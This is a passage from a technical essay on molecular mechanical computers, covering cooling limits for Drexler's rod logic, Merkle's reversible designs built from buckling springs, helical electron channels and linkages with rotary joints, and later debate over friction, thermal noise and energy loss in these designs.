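| Instructions per second per kilogram | 7.7 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| Heat per litre | 0.94 gigawatt | 2.3 gigawatts |
| Heat per kilogram | 0.46 gigawatt | 1.1 gigawatts |

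The errors therefore barely change the orders of magnitude. The energy figure falls by a factor of three, and the other two hardly change because they depend on size and speed, not heat.

The last two rows show a bigger problem than the slips. A litre of these processors would give off about as much heat as a large power station produces in electricity, and a cooling system would have to remove it.

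### How much heat a block can shed

Conduction alone cannot cool a large block. In a slab that produces heat evenly and loses it through both faces, the middle is hotter than the faces by qL²/8λ, where q is the heat produced per unit volume, L the thickness and λ the thermal conductivity. Diamond conducts heat exceptionally well, and Freitas gives its conductivity as about 2,000 watts per metre per kelvin near room temperature. Even so, with q at 10^12 watts per cubic metre, the middle of a diamond slab 1 centimetre thick would be more than 6,000 degrees hotter than its faces. At a thickness of 0.1 millimetre, the difference would be only about 0.6 degrees. A mass of loosely fitting rods conducts less well than solid diamond, but even at a twentieth of diamond's conductivity, the difference across 0.1 millimetre would be about 12 degrees. A large block can therefore work if coolant runs through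 it in channels a fraction of a millimetre apart.

*Nanosystems* describes such a system, which Drexler called fractal plumbing. Wide pipes branch repeatedly into narrower ones, like blood vessels. The design uses Murray's law, a rule from physiology for the branching that needs the least power. The cube of a pipe's radius equals the sum of the cubes of its branches' radii. For example, one pipe can feed a thousand pipes a tenth as wide. Together they have ten times the cross-section, so the fluid moves at a tenth of the speed. This keeps friction manageable in the narrow pipes, where fast flow would need very high pressure.

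The coolant also has to absorb a lot of heat in a small volume. Freitas describes Drexler's proposal to suspend tiny capsules of ice in a thin liquid such as a light hydrocarbon. The ice would melt as the capsules passed through the machine and freeze again outside it, and coatings would stop the capsules from sticking together. Melting ice absorbs 306 joules per cubic centimetre, whereas water absorbs 42 when it warms by 10 degrees. Ice also stays at 0 °C while it melts, which helps to keep the temperature even. This matters because rod errors are sensitive to temperature.

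*Entropy transport (cooling) technologies*, a revcomp.info comparison of ways to carry heat out of computers, gives Drexler's plumbing a capacity of 10 kilowatts per square centimetre of surface at 273 kelvin. The required flow seems plausible. About 33 cubic centimetres of ice must pass through each square centimetre every second, so if the coolant is one-fifth ice and the incoming pipes cover a fifth of the surface, the coolant has to flow at about 8 metres per second.

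Freitas states that the coolant would flow at near the speed of sound, but this looks like a mistake or at least a poor choice. At 1,000 metres per second, each cubic centimetre of coolant would carry about 450 joules of kinetic energy, more than the same volume of pure ice could absorb by melting. Friction in the pipes could therefore warm the machine faster than the ice cooled it.

### A cubic centimetre

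Writers after Drexler have often quoted 10^21 instructions per second for a rod-logic computer of about a cubic centimetre. A 1-centimetre cube packed solid with processors would execute 16 times as many, 1.6 × 10^22, but would give off nearly a megawatt of heat. If coolant can enter and leave through all six square centimetres of the cube's surface at the rate above, it removes 60 kilowatts. That is enough to cool 10^12 processors at 60 nanowatts each, which together execute 10^21 instructions per second and fill about 6 per cent of the cube.

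The well-known figure is the cooling limit, and it follows from Drexler's numbers. It is less certain than the single-processor figures because it assumes that the whole surface is available for plumbing. If only one face were available, the result would be 1.7 × 10^20. The cubic centimetre also leaves out the pumps, the power supply and the equipment that refreezes the ice.

The correct interlock loss also lowers the answer. At 174 aJ per instruction, 60 kilowatts supports 3.4 × 10^20 instructions per second. A designer could make up the difference by filling the cube with processors and slowing the clock tenfold. The cube would then hold 1.6 × 10^13 processors, each executing 83 million instructions per second at about 43 aJ per instruction. Together they would execute 1.3 × 10^21 instructions per second and give off 57 kilowatts. This would leave no space for coolant channels or memory,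 so a practical machine would be somewhat slower. Still, 10^21 instructions per second is a reasonable estimate for a cubic centimetre if the parts work as Drexler assumed.

The same calculation shows why a figure per litre can mislead. A block's surface area grows with the square of its size and its heat output with the cube, so larger blocks have to hold fewer processors per litre.

| Block | Heat if packed solid | Heat the coolant can remove | Instructions per second |
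|---|---|---|---|
| Cube of 0.47 mm | 100 W | 135 W | 1.7 × 10^18 |
| 1 cubic centimetre | 940 kW | 60 kW | 10^21 |
| 1 litre | 940 MW | 6 MW | 10^23 |

These figures use Drexler's 60 nanowatts. Using the recalculated loss instead would divide each entry in the last column by about three. A solid cube could run at full speed only if it were no wider than about 0.6 millimetre. A litre has a thousand times the volume of a cubic centimetre but executes only a hundred times as many instructions per second. Its total of 10^23 is about 1/160 of the packed-solid figure of 1.6 × 10^25.

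Cooling limits a kilogram in the same way. At 2,000 kilograms per cubic metre, it would be a cube about 8 centimetres on a side, with enough surface to shed 3.8 megawatts. It could therefore execute about 6 × 10^22 instructions per second, less than a hundredth of the 10^25 usually quoted.

### The 100-watt desktop machine

Drexler also considered a desktop computer that uses 100 watts. Ordinary cooling methods can remove this heat. For example, water warming by 10 degrees would have to flow past at only 2.4 cubic centimetres a second.

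A supply of 100 watts can power 1.7 × 10^9 processors at 60 nanowatts each, and together they execute 1.7 × 10^18 instructions per second. They would take up about 0.1 cubic millimetre and weigh about 0.2 milligram. With the recalculated loss, the total falls to about 6 × 10^17 instructions per second, several billion times the 10^8 operations per second that Freitas gave for a typical desktop computer of 1998. Only the figure per joule matters for a desktop machine like this, since the figures per litre and per kilogram could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without affecting the user.

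Memory would take up more space than the processors. The reference processor's 10^4 registers hold little more than a kilobyte, and a useful computer needs far more. Freitas reports that arrays of register rods could store about 10^7 bits per cubic micrometre and deliver 10^10 bits a second. A megabyte stored this way fills 0.8 cubic micrometre, more than twelve times the volume of the processor that uses it. Adding a megabyte per processor would cut the packed-solid figures per litre and per kilogram by a factor of about 13. It would hardly affect the figure for the cooled cubic centimetre, which has enough empty space for about a megabyte per processor. Memory tape could hold a thousand times as much in the same space, but Freitas puts its access speed at a tenth of the register rods'.

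All of these totals also assume that the work can be divided among an enormous number of processors. Mechanical signals travel at about the speed of sound, so a signal takes a microsecond, or more than 800 clock cycles, to cross a centimetre of diamond. Electrical links could be much faster. Neither kind of link would speed up a program whose steps must run in sequence, because it would run on a single processor, at about ten times the speed of a 1998 desktop.

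## Merkle's reversible designs: from buckling springs to links and rotary joints

Drexler's gates can avoid the Landauer limit, but erasing bits in his registers sets a minimum on the heat his processor gives off. In the 1990s Merkle worked on designs that would remove this minimum, and two decades later he returned to mechanical computing with five colleagues. Their machine has no sliding parts. They estimate that it would perform about 10^21 FLOPS per watt, roughly 60,000 times the instructions per joule usually quoted for Drexler's processor. This estimate counts only the friction in its joints.

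### Moving a bit instead of erasing it

Merkle became interested in reversible logic because of heat. In *Reversible electronic logic using switches*, Merkle (1993) observed that packing more gates into less space produces ever more heat, which will limit both density and performance unless each operation dissipates much less energy. *Two Types of Mechanical Reversible Logic*, published the same year, applied reversible logic to moving parts instead of electronic circuits.

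A register must be cleared before it can hold its next value. Drexler's register erases the old value, but a machine can instead use a copy of the bit to clear the register. Suppose register P holds a bit and register Q is blank. The machine copies P into Q, then uses Q to steer P back to blank. In principle this need not dissipate any energy, because Q's position indicates where P starts, just as Landauer's operator knew where the particle was. P is now free, and the machine can pass the bit from Q to a third register in the same way.

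A chain like this passes bits along without erasing them. It needs extra hardware because each bit occupies more than one register. At the end of the chain, the machine must still either erase the bit or run the calculation backwards, as Bennett proposed.

One of Merkle's two 1993 designs kept Drexler's sliding rods and knobs but made the whole machine reversible, not just its gates, while the other eliminated sliding.

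### Buckling springs

A thin, straight bar pressed at both ends buckles, or bows sideways, once the force is large enough. If the bar can bow in only one plane, it bows either left or right, and these two directions can represent 0 and 1. For a bar hinged at both ends, Euler's formula gives the buckling force as π²EI/L², where E is the stiffness of the material, I depends on the bar's thickness and L is the bar's length. A diamond bar 1 nanometre thick and 20 nanometres long would buckle at about 1.2 nanonewtons, close to the force that Drexler used to align his rods.

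Such a bar behaves like Landauer's particle, with a hill that the clock can raise and lower. A relaxed bar has one valley, the straight position. Compressing it raises a hill in the middle and leaves a valley on each side. If a neighbouring bar that has already bowed pushes on it during the compression, it bows in the direction of the push. The push can be far weaker than the force of the clock, but it must be strong enough to overcome thermal motion. If bowing the wrong way takes 28 kT more energy than bowing the right way, thermal motion will cause an error about once in 10^12 operations.

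Relaxing the bar without regard to its direction would merge the two valleys into one, erasing the bit and dissipating the Landauer energy. The loss disappears if the next bar already holds a copy of the bit and pushes in the same direction while the clock relaxes the first bar, leaving the first bar only one path back to straight. The parametric quantron, the superconducting device that Merkle compared with rod logic in 1989, works on a similar principle.

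Buckling-spring logic has no sliding surfaces or colliding knobs. It therefore also avoids a possible chemical problem raised as an objection to rod logic, that knobs pressed together might bond and stick. The remaining energy losses come from vibration and from the slight heating and cooling of the bars as they bend. The loss per operation shrinks as the clock slows. Neither of the 1993 designs needs cooling below room temperature.

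### Single electrons on a screw

Merkle's next reversible design, *Helical logic* (Merkle and Drexler 1996), moved electrons instead of atoms. The presence of an electron in a given place represents 1 and its absence 0. Each electron sits in a helical channel. An electric field at right angles to the axis of the helix fills the whole device and rotates. The field holds the electron on one side of its loop, so as the field turns, the electron moves along the helix, much as an Archimedean screw lifts water. Each loop could carry a separate bit.

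A gate consists of two neighbouring helices, one of which splits into two branches. If the other helix carries an electron where the branches part, that electron's charge repels the electron in the splitting helix and sends it down the farther branch. Otherwise, the moving electron takes the nearer branch. Freitas notes that one electron can therefore switch another. Reversing the rotation of the field would run the gate backwards. Two branches can merge into one without loss if a neighbouring electron still marks which branch the electron came from.

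Merkle and Drexler judged that the loss could very likely be cut below 10^-27 joule per operation at 1 kelvin and 10 gigahertz, but said this needed further analysis to confirm. The low temperature helps because the signals are weak. Two electrons 10 nanometres apart in a vacuum repel each other with an energy of about 23 zJ. That is less than 6 kT at room temperature, too little for reliable switching, but about 1,700 kT at 1 kelvin. Surrounding material would weaken the repulsion at both temperatures.

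The claimed loss is nearly 10,000 times below the Landauer limit at 1 kelvin. A perfect refrigerator would need about 299 units of work to move one unit of heat from 1 kelvin to room temperature, so the total energy use would be about 3 × 10^-25 joule per operation. A real refrigerator would need much more.

### Why the next design had no sliding parts

Interest in all such schemes then faded. Frank (2018), in *Back to the Future*, recalls that researchers on reversible computing in the 1990s, himself included, thought a practical version might be close. But ordinary chips improved so quickly that any alternative would have had to beat both existing chips and several future generations, and funding agencies saw little reason to fund one.

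Merkle's next mechanical design appeared in *Molecular Mechanical Computing Systems* (2016), a report from the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing in California. His co-authors were Freitas, Tad Hogg, Thomas Moore, Matthew Moses and James Ryley. The same six described the logic more fully in *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (2019).

Merkle and his coauthors argued that earlier mechanical computers had too many kinds of parts, such as sliding plates, gears, shafts, springs, ratchets and clutches. These add friction and mass, and make the machine harder to build. Memory seemed to require some of this complexity. A machine that stores a bit must be able to disconnect it from an input that has since changed, most obviously with something like a clutch.

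The new design uses only links and rotary joints, which stay connected at all times. A link is a stiff bar, and a rotary joint connects two links and lets them turn in one plane. In a molecular version, the links could be diamond or carbon nanotubes, and each joint could turn on single chemical bonds, which have no rubbing surfaces and cannot wear.

### A lock and a balance

The design starts from a four-bar linkage, which is a hinged parallelogram. Two side links of equal length stand on fixed joints, a third bar connects their tops, and the base counts as the fourth. The top bar can swing to the right and back while staying level. Merkle and colleagues use upright side links to represent 0 and links leaning to the right to represent 1. Another link between the base and the top bar doesn't affect the linkage's motion if it is parallel to the side links and has the same length. If its length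 or angle differs, its end must follow a different arc, and the linkage jams.

A lock uses this jamming to store and test bits. It consists of two four-bar linkages joined by a connecting link. The connecting link is as long as the side links and starts out parallel to all of them, so either linkage can move. When one linkage leans over, it tilts the connecting link out of parallel with the other linkage's side links. The other linkage then jams until the first returns upright.

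The geometry leaves no exceptions. If the two linkages lean at angles θ0 and θ1, the connecting link keeps its length only when

sin(θ0/2) × sin(θ1/2) × cos((θ0 + θ1)/2) = 0

The cosine is never zero for leans of less than 90 degrees, so at least one of the two angles must be zero. Both linkages can be at 0, or either one can be at 1, but not both.

Real links bend a little, so Merkle and colleagues also analysed a lock in which a spring replaces one of the links. They found that a small force on the leaning linkage can hold back a large force on the jammed one. By the geometry above, if one linkage leans at 45 degrees and a load bends the jammed one by 0.01 radian, holding the lock in place takes about 1 per cent of the load's torque. A lock therefore works as an amplifier, like a transistor, because a weak signal can control a strong one.

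The strong signal comes through a balance, a bar with a joint at each end and one in the middle. The clock pushes on the middle joint, and if a lock holds one end still, the other end has to move. Merkle and colleagues attach a lock to each end, so the data determine which end moves. The surrounding machine has to ensure that the data jam exactly one lock before the clock pushes.

Each bit therefore needs two links, one that moves for a 0 and one that moves for a 1. If neither has moved, the bit is blank. Engineers call this dual-rail logic. One advantage is that a NOT gate needs no extra hardware, since swapping the two links reverses the bit.

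### How a chain of cells stores a bit

Memory comes from a shift register, a row of cells that pass bits along. Each cell has a balance, two holding locks for the incoming bit, and an output lock. Four clock signals drive the cells in turn, each a quarter of a cycle behind the one before. When the cycle starts, the incoming bit has already jammed one of cell 1's holding locks.

1. In the first quarter, the clock pushes cell 1's balance. The free end moves and takes one half of the output lock with it, which sets the holding locks of cell 2.
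2. In the second quarter, the clock pushes cell 2's balance, and cell 2's output lock takes on the bit.
3. In the third quarter, the clock withdraws cell 1's balance. Cell 1's output returns to rest, along with the links that connect it to cell 2. Cell 2 keeps the bit, because its output lock prevents its balance from tipping the other way.
4. In the last quarter, the clock withdraws cell 2, by which time the next cell holds the bit.

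Cell 1 becomes blank in step 3 while a copy remains in cell 2, so no information is lost. Because the copy leaves only one of cell 1's two outputs free to move, reversing the clock would send the bit back the way it came. Merkle and colleagues point out that running the clock generator backwards sends data from the outputs to the inputs. These steps use the copy-and-clear method described above, which eliminates the erasure in Drexler's registers.

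Memory built from links and rotary joints also takes up far more room. One bit needs a ring of four cells, or twelve locks. Each lock in the molecular design has 120,695 atoms and measures about 27 × 32 × 7 nanometres, so a stored bit occupies around 70,000 cubic nanometres, compared with 40 for a bit in Drexler's register. Merkle and colleagues also sketch a denser memory cell, but it reads and writes more slowly and needs parts other than links and joints.

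The four-phase clock also prevents force from building up along a long train of connected linkages. Each cell can push on only one neighbour at a time before the force meets a jammed lock, so a long chain needs no more force at any point than a short one. Eight one-bit adders connected in this way can add two 8-bit numbers in two clock cycles.

### NAND and Fredkin gates

A NAND gate uses locks and balances to guide a single push. The two links for input A jam one lock of a pair, and the links for input B do the same in other locks. The clock pushes a main balance, whose free end drives further balances, each of which passes the push along whichever side its locks leave open. The push ends at the output link for 0 if A and B are both 1, and at the output link for 1 otherwise. NAND gates alone can implement any logic function, but Merkle and colleagues also design NOR and XOR gates directly.

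The NAND gate's output returns to rest when the clock and inputs do, so the gate has no memory of its own. Its inputs must stay in place until then, as in a rod-logic gate.

They also designed a Fredkin gate, named after Edward Fredkin, which is reversible by itself. It has three inputs and three outputs, and the first bit passes through unchanged. If that bit is 1, the gate swaps the other two; otherwise it leaves them alone. Applying the gate twice restores the original bits, so each output pattern corresponds to exactly one input pattern. To compute an AND, the machine feeds in A, B and a 0. The third output is then A AND B, since it equals B when A is 1 and 0 when A is 0. The second output holds a leftover bit, (NOT A) AND B, that the machine must later undo.

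### The friction of a single bond

The energy estimate depends on how much a joint resists turning. Hogg, Moses and Allis (2017) calculated this from simulations of individual atoms in *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines*. Drag on a good joint is so slight that a rotor barely slows during any simulation short enough to run, so they inferred the drag from the random kicks the rotor receives, which show up long before it has slowed. The same thermal motion causes both the kicks and the drag, and a theorem of statistical physics relates the size of one to the other.

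They tested the method on one carbon nanotube turning inside another, where the drag was large enough to measure directly. The method and the direct measurement gave similar answers. The drag coefficient, which is the resisting torque divided by the speed of rotation, was 2.9 × 10^-33 joule-second. An earlier study at higher speeds implied 3.4 × 10^-33.

The joint meant for molecular machines has no nested surfaces, and its rotor is a hexagonal slab of diamond with 200 carbon and 150 hydrogen atoms. At each end, a straight chain of four carbon atoms with a triple bond in the middle connects the rotor to a diamond housing, and the rotor turns about the chain's single bonds. Hogg and colleagues simulated the joint five times for 5 nanoseconds each, starting the rotor at 16 billion revolutions a second. Each run took about 44 hours on a desktop computer. The rotor hardly slowed, and they estimated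 a drag coefficient of (2.4 ± 0.9) × 10^-35 joule-second from its random kicks, 120 times lower than the figure for the nanotubes.

Nobody can yet make this molecule. Similar four-carbon chains have worked as axles in nanocars, molecules with ball-shaped carbon wheels, which is experimental evidence that the joint would turn and stay intact, but no experiment supports the drag estimate. The simulation treated atoms as classical particles, although hydrogen vibrations at room temperature follow quantum rules. Hogg and colleagues repeated the calculation with the bonds to hydrogen held rigid and found the same drag within the margin of error.

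The joint's energy does vary slightly with the rotor's angle. The rotor crosses three barriers of 0.83 zJ, about a fifth of kT, in each full turn. At the simulated speed, climbing them takes more than 100 times as much energy as friction does. The rotor returns that energy on the way down, so it is lost only if the drive cannot reuse it.

### From one joint to 10^21 FLOPS per watt

The torque that resists a turning joint is the drag coefficient k times the angular speed, so the power lost is k times the square of the speed. Turning through an angle φ in a time t therefore loses

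E = k × (φ/t)² × t = kφ²/t

The loss per movement is proportional to speed, as it is for drag on a rod. Merkle and colleagues assume a frequency of 100 megahertz and a turn of about 1 radian (57 degrees) in 10 nanoseconds. Each joint then loses 2.4 × 10^-35 / 10^-8 = 2.4 × 10^-27 joule. A lock has about ten joints, so it loses roughly 2.4 × 10^-26 joule.

The 2016 report estimated that a whole NAND operation loses 3.9 × 10^-26 joule, about 74,000 times below the Landauer limit. That estimate predates the published friction study and uses a drag coefficient less than a quarter as large. With the 2017 value, the loss is about 1.7 × 10^-25 joule, equal to the friction in seven locks and about 17,000 times below the Landauer limit.

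At 10^21 FLOPS per watt, each floating-point operation uses 10^-21 joules, or 1 zJ. At 3.9 × 10^-26 joules per gate operation, that is enough for about 26,000 gate operations. This is a reasonable allowance, since the central multiplication takes about 6,000 NAND operations, which leaves room for the exponents, shifting and rounding, but little for fetching instructions, moving data or memory. With the 2017 drag coefficient, 26,000 gate operations per FLOP gives between 2 and 3 × 10^20 FLOPS per watt.

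The clock lowers the figure further. A four-phase clock moves a link out in one quarter of a cycle and back in another, which at 100 megahertz leaves 2.5 nanoseconds for each movement instead of 10. The two movements, each four times as fast, together lose eight times as much energy as a single 10-nanosecond movement. A gate of seven locks would then lose about 1.4 × 10^-24 joule, and the machine would reach roughly 3 × 10^19 FLOPS per watt. Slowing the clock to 12.5 megahertz would recover the factor of eight.

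| Design | Claimed loss per operation (J) | With ideal refrigeration (J) | Speed | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rod logic, one interlock | 1.3 × 10^-22 | 1.3 × 10^-22 | 0.1 ns per movement | 300 K |
| Parametric quantron | 10^-24 | 7.5 × 10^-23 | 1 ns per switch | 4 K |
| Helical logic | under 10^-27 | under 3 × 10^-25 | 10 GHz | 1 K |
| Links and joints, 2016 report | 3.9 × 10^-26 | 3.9 × 10^-26 | 100 MHz | 300 K |
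| Links and joints, 2017 drag | 1.7 × 10^-25 | 1.7 × 10^-25 | 100 MHz | 300 K |

In theory, helical logic loses about as much energy per operation as links and joints once refrigeration is included, and it runs a hundred times faster.

Links and joints lose some of their advantage when measured by computing per unit of volume. A cubic centimetre holds about 1.7 × 10^17 locks. If each gate takes ten of them, the block performs about 6 × 10^19 FLOPS, an order of magnitude less than the 10^21 instructions per second of Drexler's cooled cubic centimetre. However, friction would release only about 0.3 watt, against 60 kilowatts for the rods. Cooling therefore no longer limits the density of link logic, which depends instead on the size and speed of its parts, so the figures also scale up to larger blocks. A kilogram of such gates would perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOPS, several times what a kilogram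 of rod logic could with Drexler's cooling, and its joints would give off less than a kilowatt.

### What the estimate leaves out

All of these figures assume that friction in the joints is the only loss. Merkle and colleagues name several other sources of dissipation that a computer would have to avoid to benefit fully from the low friction. They assume a clock but do not design a molecular one. They write that describing how to build it is beyond the scope of their paper, though links and joints would suffice. The clock generator they illustrate uses cams and followers, which reintroduce the kind of contact that the logic avoids.

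The drive could easily lose more energy than the joints. To check the forces on a lock, Merkle and colleagues imagine half its mass, 9 × 10^-22 kilogram, swinging 10 nanometres to either side at 100 megahertz. The peak force is 3.6 piconewtons, less than a thousandth of what would break a carbon–carbon bond. But the moving parts reach 6.3 metres per second and carry 18 zJ of kinetic energy, over 4 kT. To lose no more than the joints, the drive would have to recover all but about a millionth of this energy each cycle, which corresponds to a Q factor of several million.

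With a Q of 10,000, the upper end for atomic force microscope arms at such frequencies, a lock would lose about 10^-23 joule per cycle. That is a few hundred times below the Landauer limit but more than 400 times the friction loss in the joints, and it would reduce the whole machine to roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOPS per watt. The assumed mass and stroke are deliberately large, so a well-designed lock might do several times better. Even so, reaching the headline figure would require a mechanical drive with a far higher Q than those microscope arms have.

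The bumps in the joints pose a smaller version of the same problem. Merkle and colleagues suggest that the clock could store and return the energy needed to cross them. They also propose setting the joints at the two ends of a link 60 degrees out of step, so that one climbs a bump as the other descends. With the simple threefold pattern found in the simulation, the bumps would cancel exactly.

The 1 zJ available for each FLOP is about a third of the energy needed to erase a single bit. If the machine erased one 32-bit result per FLOP, erasure alone would use 92 zJ, and efficiency would fall from 10^21 to about 10^19 FLOPS per watt. Merkle and colleagues accept that their machine would need reversible gates throughout, and that only then could it perform arbitrarily many operations per joule by running slowly. Software would have to follow Bennett's method and undo nearly all of its intermediate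 results, which takes extra steps and storage that the FLOPS figure does not include.

Correcting errors also requires erasure, because the machine must eventually discard the record of which gate failed. If one gate operation in a million went wrong, that record would take about 21 bits per error. Erasing it would add 6 × 10^-26 joule to the average operation, more than the 2016 report's estimate for the gate itself. At one error in 100 million the added energy would be negligible, so the estimate requires gates that are quite reliable but not extraordinarily so.

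The drag may also differ in a real machine, because the simulated rotor spun freely in its housing, while a joint in a lock pulls on other links and sits near other rotors. Merkle and colleagues note that the links could increase drag by coupling the joint to its surroundings, or reduce it by stopping the rotor from tilting, and that interactions between nearby rotors could limit how tightly a designer can pack them. The machine would also turn its joints about a thousand times more slowly than the simulation did, so the estimate assumes that drag stays proportional to speed over that range.

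Frank takes a similar view of reversible computing in general. He knows of no valid argument from fundamental physics that would rule out ever smaller losses, but he considers it really hard to engineer a system that computes something interesting without producing significant entropy at each step. For links and joints, the friction calculation supports the first point, and the missing drive illustrates the second.

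### Patents and larger models

Merkle, Freitas, Hogg, Moses and Ryley applied for a patent on the design. Their application, *Mechanical Computing Systems* (2017), covers reversible computation as well as links made of diamond or fullerenes. The US patent office granted *Mechanical computing systems* (2019) in November 2019 and another patent, *Mechanical computing systems* (2020), in May 2020. CBN Nano Technologies, a private company, holds both. An inventor can patent the arrangement of the parts without building a working molecular version.

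The logic does not depend on size, so engineers can try it with larger parts. Merkle and colleagues give plans for a demonstration model made from pegboard, bolts and 3D-printed links. They also describe a version that microchip factories could make, in which thin flexible strips, called flexures, replace the joints. With strips 2 micrometres wide, a chip 2.8 centimetres on a side could hold the mechanical equivalent of 2,200 transistors, about as many as the Intel 4004. *Material Logic*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes polymer logic gates that also use flexure linkages. The engineers printed gates by three methods and tested the gates made by one of them, which behaved as their computer model predicted. These gates confirm that linkages can do logic, but they don't test the friction of a single bond, on which the energy estimate depends.

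Some of the designers have since turned to electronics. Merkle, Freitas and Damian Allis, the chemist who worked on the friction study, designed a 7,694-atom transistor, which Allis presents in *Design Of A Molecular Field Effect Transistor (mFET)* (2025). It has about a sixteenth as many atoms as one molecular lock.

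## Whether the parts would move as assumed: friction, vibration and noise

The energy estimates for rod logic and for Merkle's links assume that the parts move with very little resistance. Drexler calculated the resistance from a model of smooth solids, and Merkle's group took theirs from a simulation of a joint that nobody has made. Other researchers have since measured or simulated surfaces that resemble those in the designs. Critics have also asked whether parts this small would hold still, keep their shape and separate after touching.

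### Sliding friction

Heat in a solid consists of vibrations that travel in every direction at about the speed of sound. Physicists treat them as particles, called phonons, that carry momentum. Some of the phonons that reach the boundary between a rod and its channel cross it. If the rod is still, the momentum they carry one way balances the momentum they carry the other way. If the rod slides, the phonons leaving it take away some of its forward momentum, and those arriving from the channel do not replace it. This is the phonon drag behind Drexler's figures. Its size is roughly

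F ≈ τ × u × A × v/c

where τ is the fraction of phonons that cross, u the vibrational energy per unit volume, A the area of contact, v the sliding speed and c the speed of sound.

The four sides of Drexler's example rod have an area of about 264 square nanometres, and diamond at room temperature holds around 10^8 joules of vibrational energy per cubic metre. If every phonon crossed, the rod would lose about 30 zJ per movement, so Drexler's estimate of 0.05 zJ requires that only about one in 700 crosses. That is plausible for clean surfaces, because solids that touch without bonding are only weakly coupled and most vibrations reflect at the boundary. But the loss depends directly on τ, the fraction of phonons that cross, which varies with the atoms on each surface and how hard the surfaces press together.

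The formula also assumes that the surfaces have no bumps to catch on. Real surfaces come close to this when their patterns of atoms do not match. Some atoms then climb bumps while others descend, so the forces nearly cancel and very little force is needed to start sliding. Physicists call this superlubricity.

Nested carbon nanotubes are a good test because they have atomically smooth walls and are about as wide as a logic rod. Cumings and Zettl (2000), in *Low-Friction Nanoscale Linear Bearing Realized from Multiwall Carbon Nanotubes*, extended such tubes like telescopes inside an electron microscope, and the attraction between the walls pulled the inner tubes back in. They used this motion to set upper limits on both static and sliding friction, and they saw no atomic-scale wear after repeated cycles. The experiment supports the claim that dry, atomically smooth parts can slide without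 damage. But these limits do not show how drag behaves at 16 metres per second, and friction microscopes typically move their tips millions of times more slowly. As late as 2013, researchers who simulated rotating nanotube bearings had only one measurement to compare their results with.

Simulations reach higher speeds, with mixed results. Li's *Simulating Fullerene Ball Bearings of Ultra-low Friction* modelled ball bearings made of nanotubes with ball-shaped carbon molecules rolling between them. The lowest friction was about 5 × 10^-16 newton per atom. If that force acted on each of roughly 5,000 surface atoms of a logic rod, the rod would lose about 2.6 zJ per movement, fifty times Drexler's figure for sliding. The comparison is loose, because rolling differs from sliding and friction depends on speed. At that friction, the loss per interlock would rise from 0.13 to about 0.45 zJ, still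 about a sixth of the Landauer limit.

The smooth model omits some sources of friction. Certain double-walled nanotubes develop flat facets, and a slight turn or pull on one wall makes the facets rearrange around the whole tube, which absorbs energy. Edges also strongly affect friction at this scale, and their effect is hard to calculate. A rod covered in knobs has many edges. Critics of *Nanosystems* add that even the best simulated nanotube bearings seem to have orders of magnitude more friction than Drexler assumed.

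If the rod's sliding drag were a thousand times Drexler's estimate, each interlock would lose about 6.4 zJ, more than twice the Landauer limit. Rod logic would then lose its main advantage at full speed. Merkle's links are less vulnerable to this problem because their joints turn on single bonds. In the simulations in *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines*, these bonds had far less drag than nested nanotubes.

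### What drag implies about noise

The vibrations that slow a moving rod also push it at random, so a rod that experiences more friction also experiences more noise. The fluctuation-dissipation theorem gives the exact relation. If ζ is the drag coefficient (the resisting force divided by the speed), the random force has a mean square of 4kTζ per hertz of bandwidth.

In 2023 a critic of rod logic used this theorem to argue that Drexler had considered how thermal motion makes a rod vibrate but not how it moves the whole rod. Using Drexler's own numbers, the critic estimated that thermal motion would typically displace a rod by about 0.7 nanometre during a cycle, the distance that causes an error. This is reasonable for a free rod, which at its thermal speed of about 5 metres per second travels half a nanometre in the 0.1 nanosecond that switching takes.

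Defenders answered that the rod is not free to move when another rod reads it, because a spring presses its alignment knob against a stop. They compared the stop to a chemical bond, arguing that if thermal motion could push a rod 0.7 nanometres against the force holding it there, it should also break ordinary molecules apart at room temperature, which it does not.

The critic conceded that the displacement claim is wrong if the mechanism works as described. More drag means stronger kicks, but it also damps the rod's response to them, and the two effects cancel once the rod has settled. The chance of finding the rod a given distance from its stop then depends only on the temperature and the energy needed to move it there. Drexler's error estimate of 10^-67 therefore holds even if his drag figure is a thousand times too low, provided the rod has time to settle.

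The critic restated the objection, saying that thermal kinetic energy should not be comparable to the energy of the switching motion. For Drexler's rod, the thermal kinetic energy is about 2 zJ and the energy of the switching motion is about 24 zJ, so thermal motion noticeably disturbs the movement but does not dominate it.

Another part of the argument concerned quantum mechanics. Anything that holds an object in place must respond to its position, and the uncertainty principle requires a response that is both precise and fast to exert a random force of its own. Physicists call this back-action. With Δx as the uncertainty in position and ΔF the random force,

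Δx × ΔF ≥ (ħ/2) × bandwidth

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-second, and the bandwidth measures how quickly the mechanism responds.

A defender assumed 10 gigahertz and 0.7 nanometre and calculated a force of about 1.5 femtonewtons, roughly a millionth of the nanonewton that the springs exert. The critic replied that both inputs were too lenient. A blocked rod is under about ten times the force that moves a free one, so the mechanism must respond within about 10 picoseconds, or at 100 gigahertz. It must also hold the rod's position to well within 0.7 nanometre, because an uncertainty as large as the error threshold would cause an error about one time in ten.

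For a bandwidth of 100 gigahertz and a distance of 0.07 nanometre, the quantum minimum for the random force is about 0.5 piconewton, if the bandwidth is converted to radians per second. The thermal force implied by Drexler's sliding drag, over the same bandwidth, is about 2.5 piconewtons. Both forces are far too weak to dislodge a rod, and the critic accepted that the numbers in *Nanosystems* keep it in place, but objected that the two forces are suspiciously close. Mechanical devices at room temperature normally have noise far above the quantum minimum, so a design only a few times above it has probably underestimated its drag, perhaps by more than a factor of 100. This is an inference from how real devices behave, and it does not identify the missing loss.

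### How much more energy the rods might lose

The same critic did identify one loss that no design can avoid. Squeezing a crystal changes the frequencies of its thermal vibrations, some more than others, and energy then flows between the vibrations until they are back in balance. This flow turns some of the work of squeezing into heat, even in a flawless crystal. The effect, called Akhiezer damping, limits the product of a resonator's Q factor and its frequency. For diamond, the limit is on the order of 10^13 hertz.

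The drive spring of a blocked rod stores about 500 zJ. To lose no more than about 2 zJ per cycle, the amount Drexler allowed for a moving rod, it needs a quality factor (Q) of about 1,500 at 5 gigahertz. The product of Q and frequency is then 7 × 10^12 hertz, close to what perfect diamond could achieve. A rod that moves freely needs a Q of only 70, so the springs have the stricter requirement. The critic expected rods that slide against and strike one another to lose about a thousand times more than this ideal, and later argued for a lower bound on dissipation 100 to 1,000 times above Drexler's figure.

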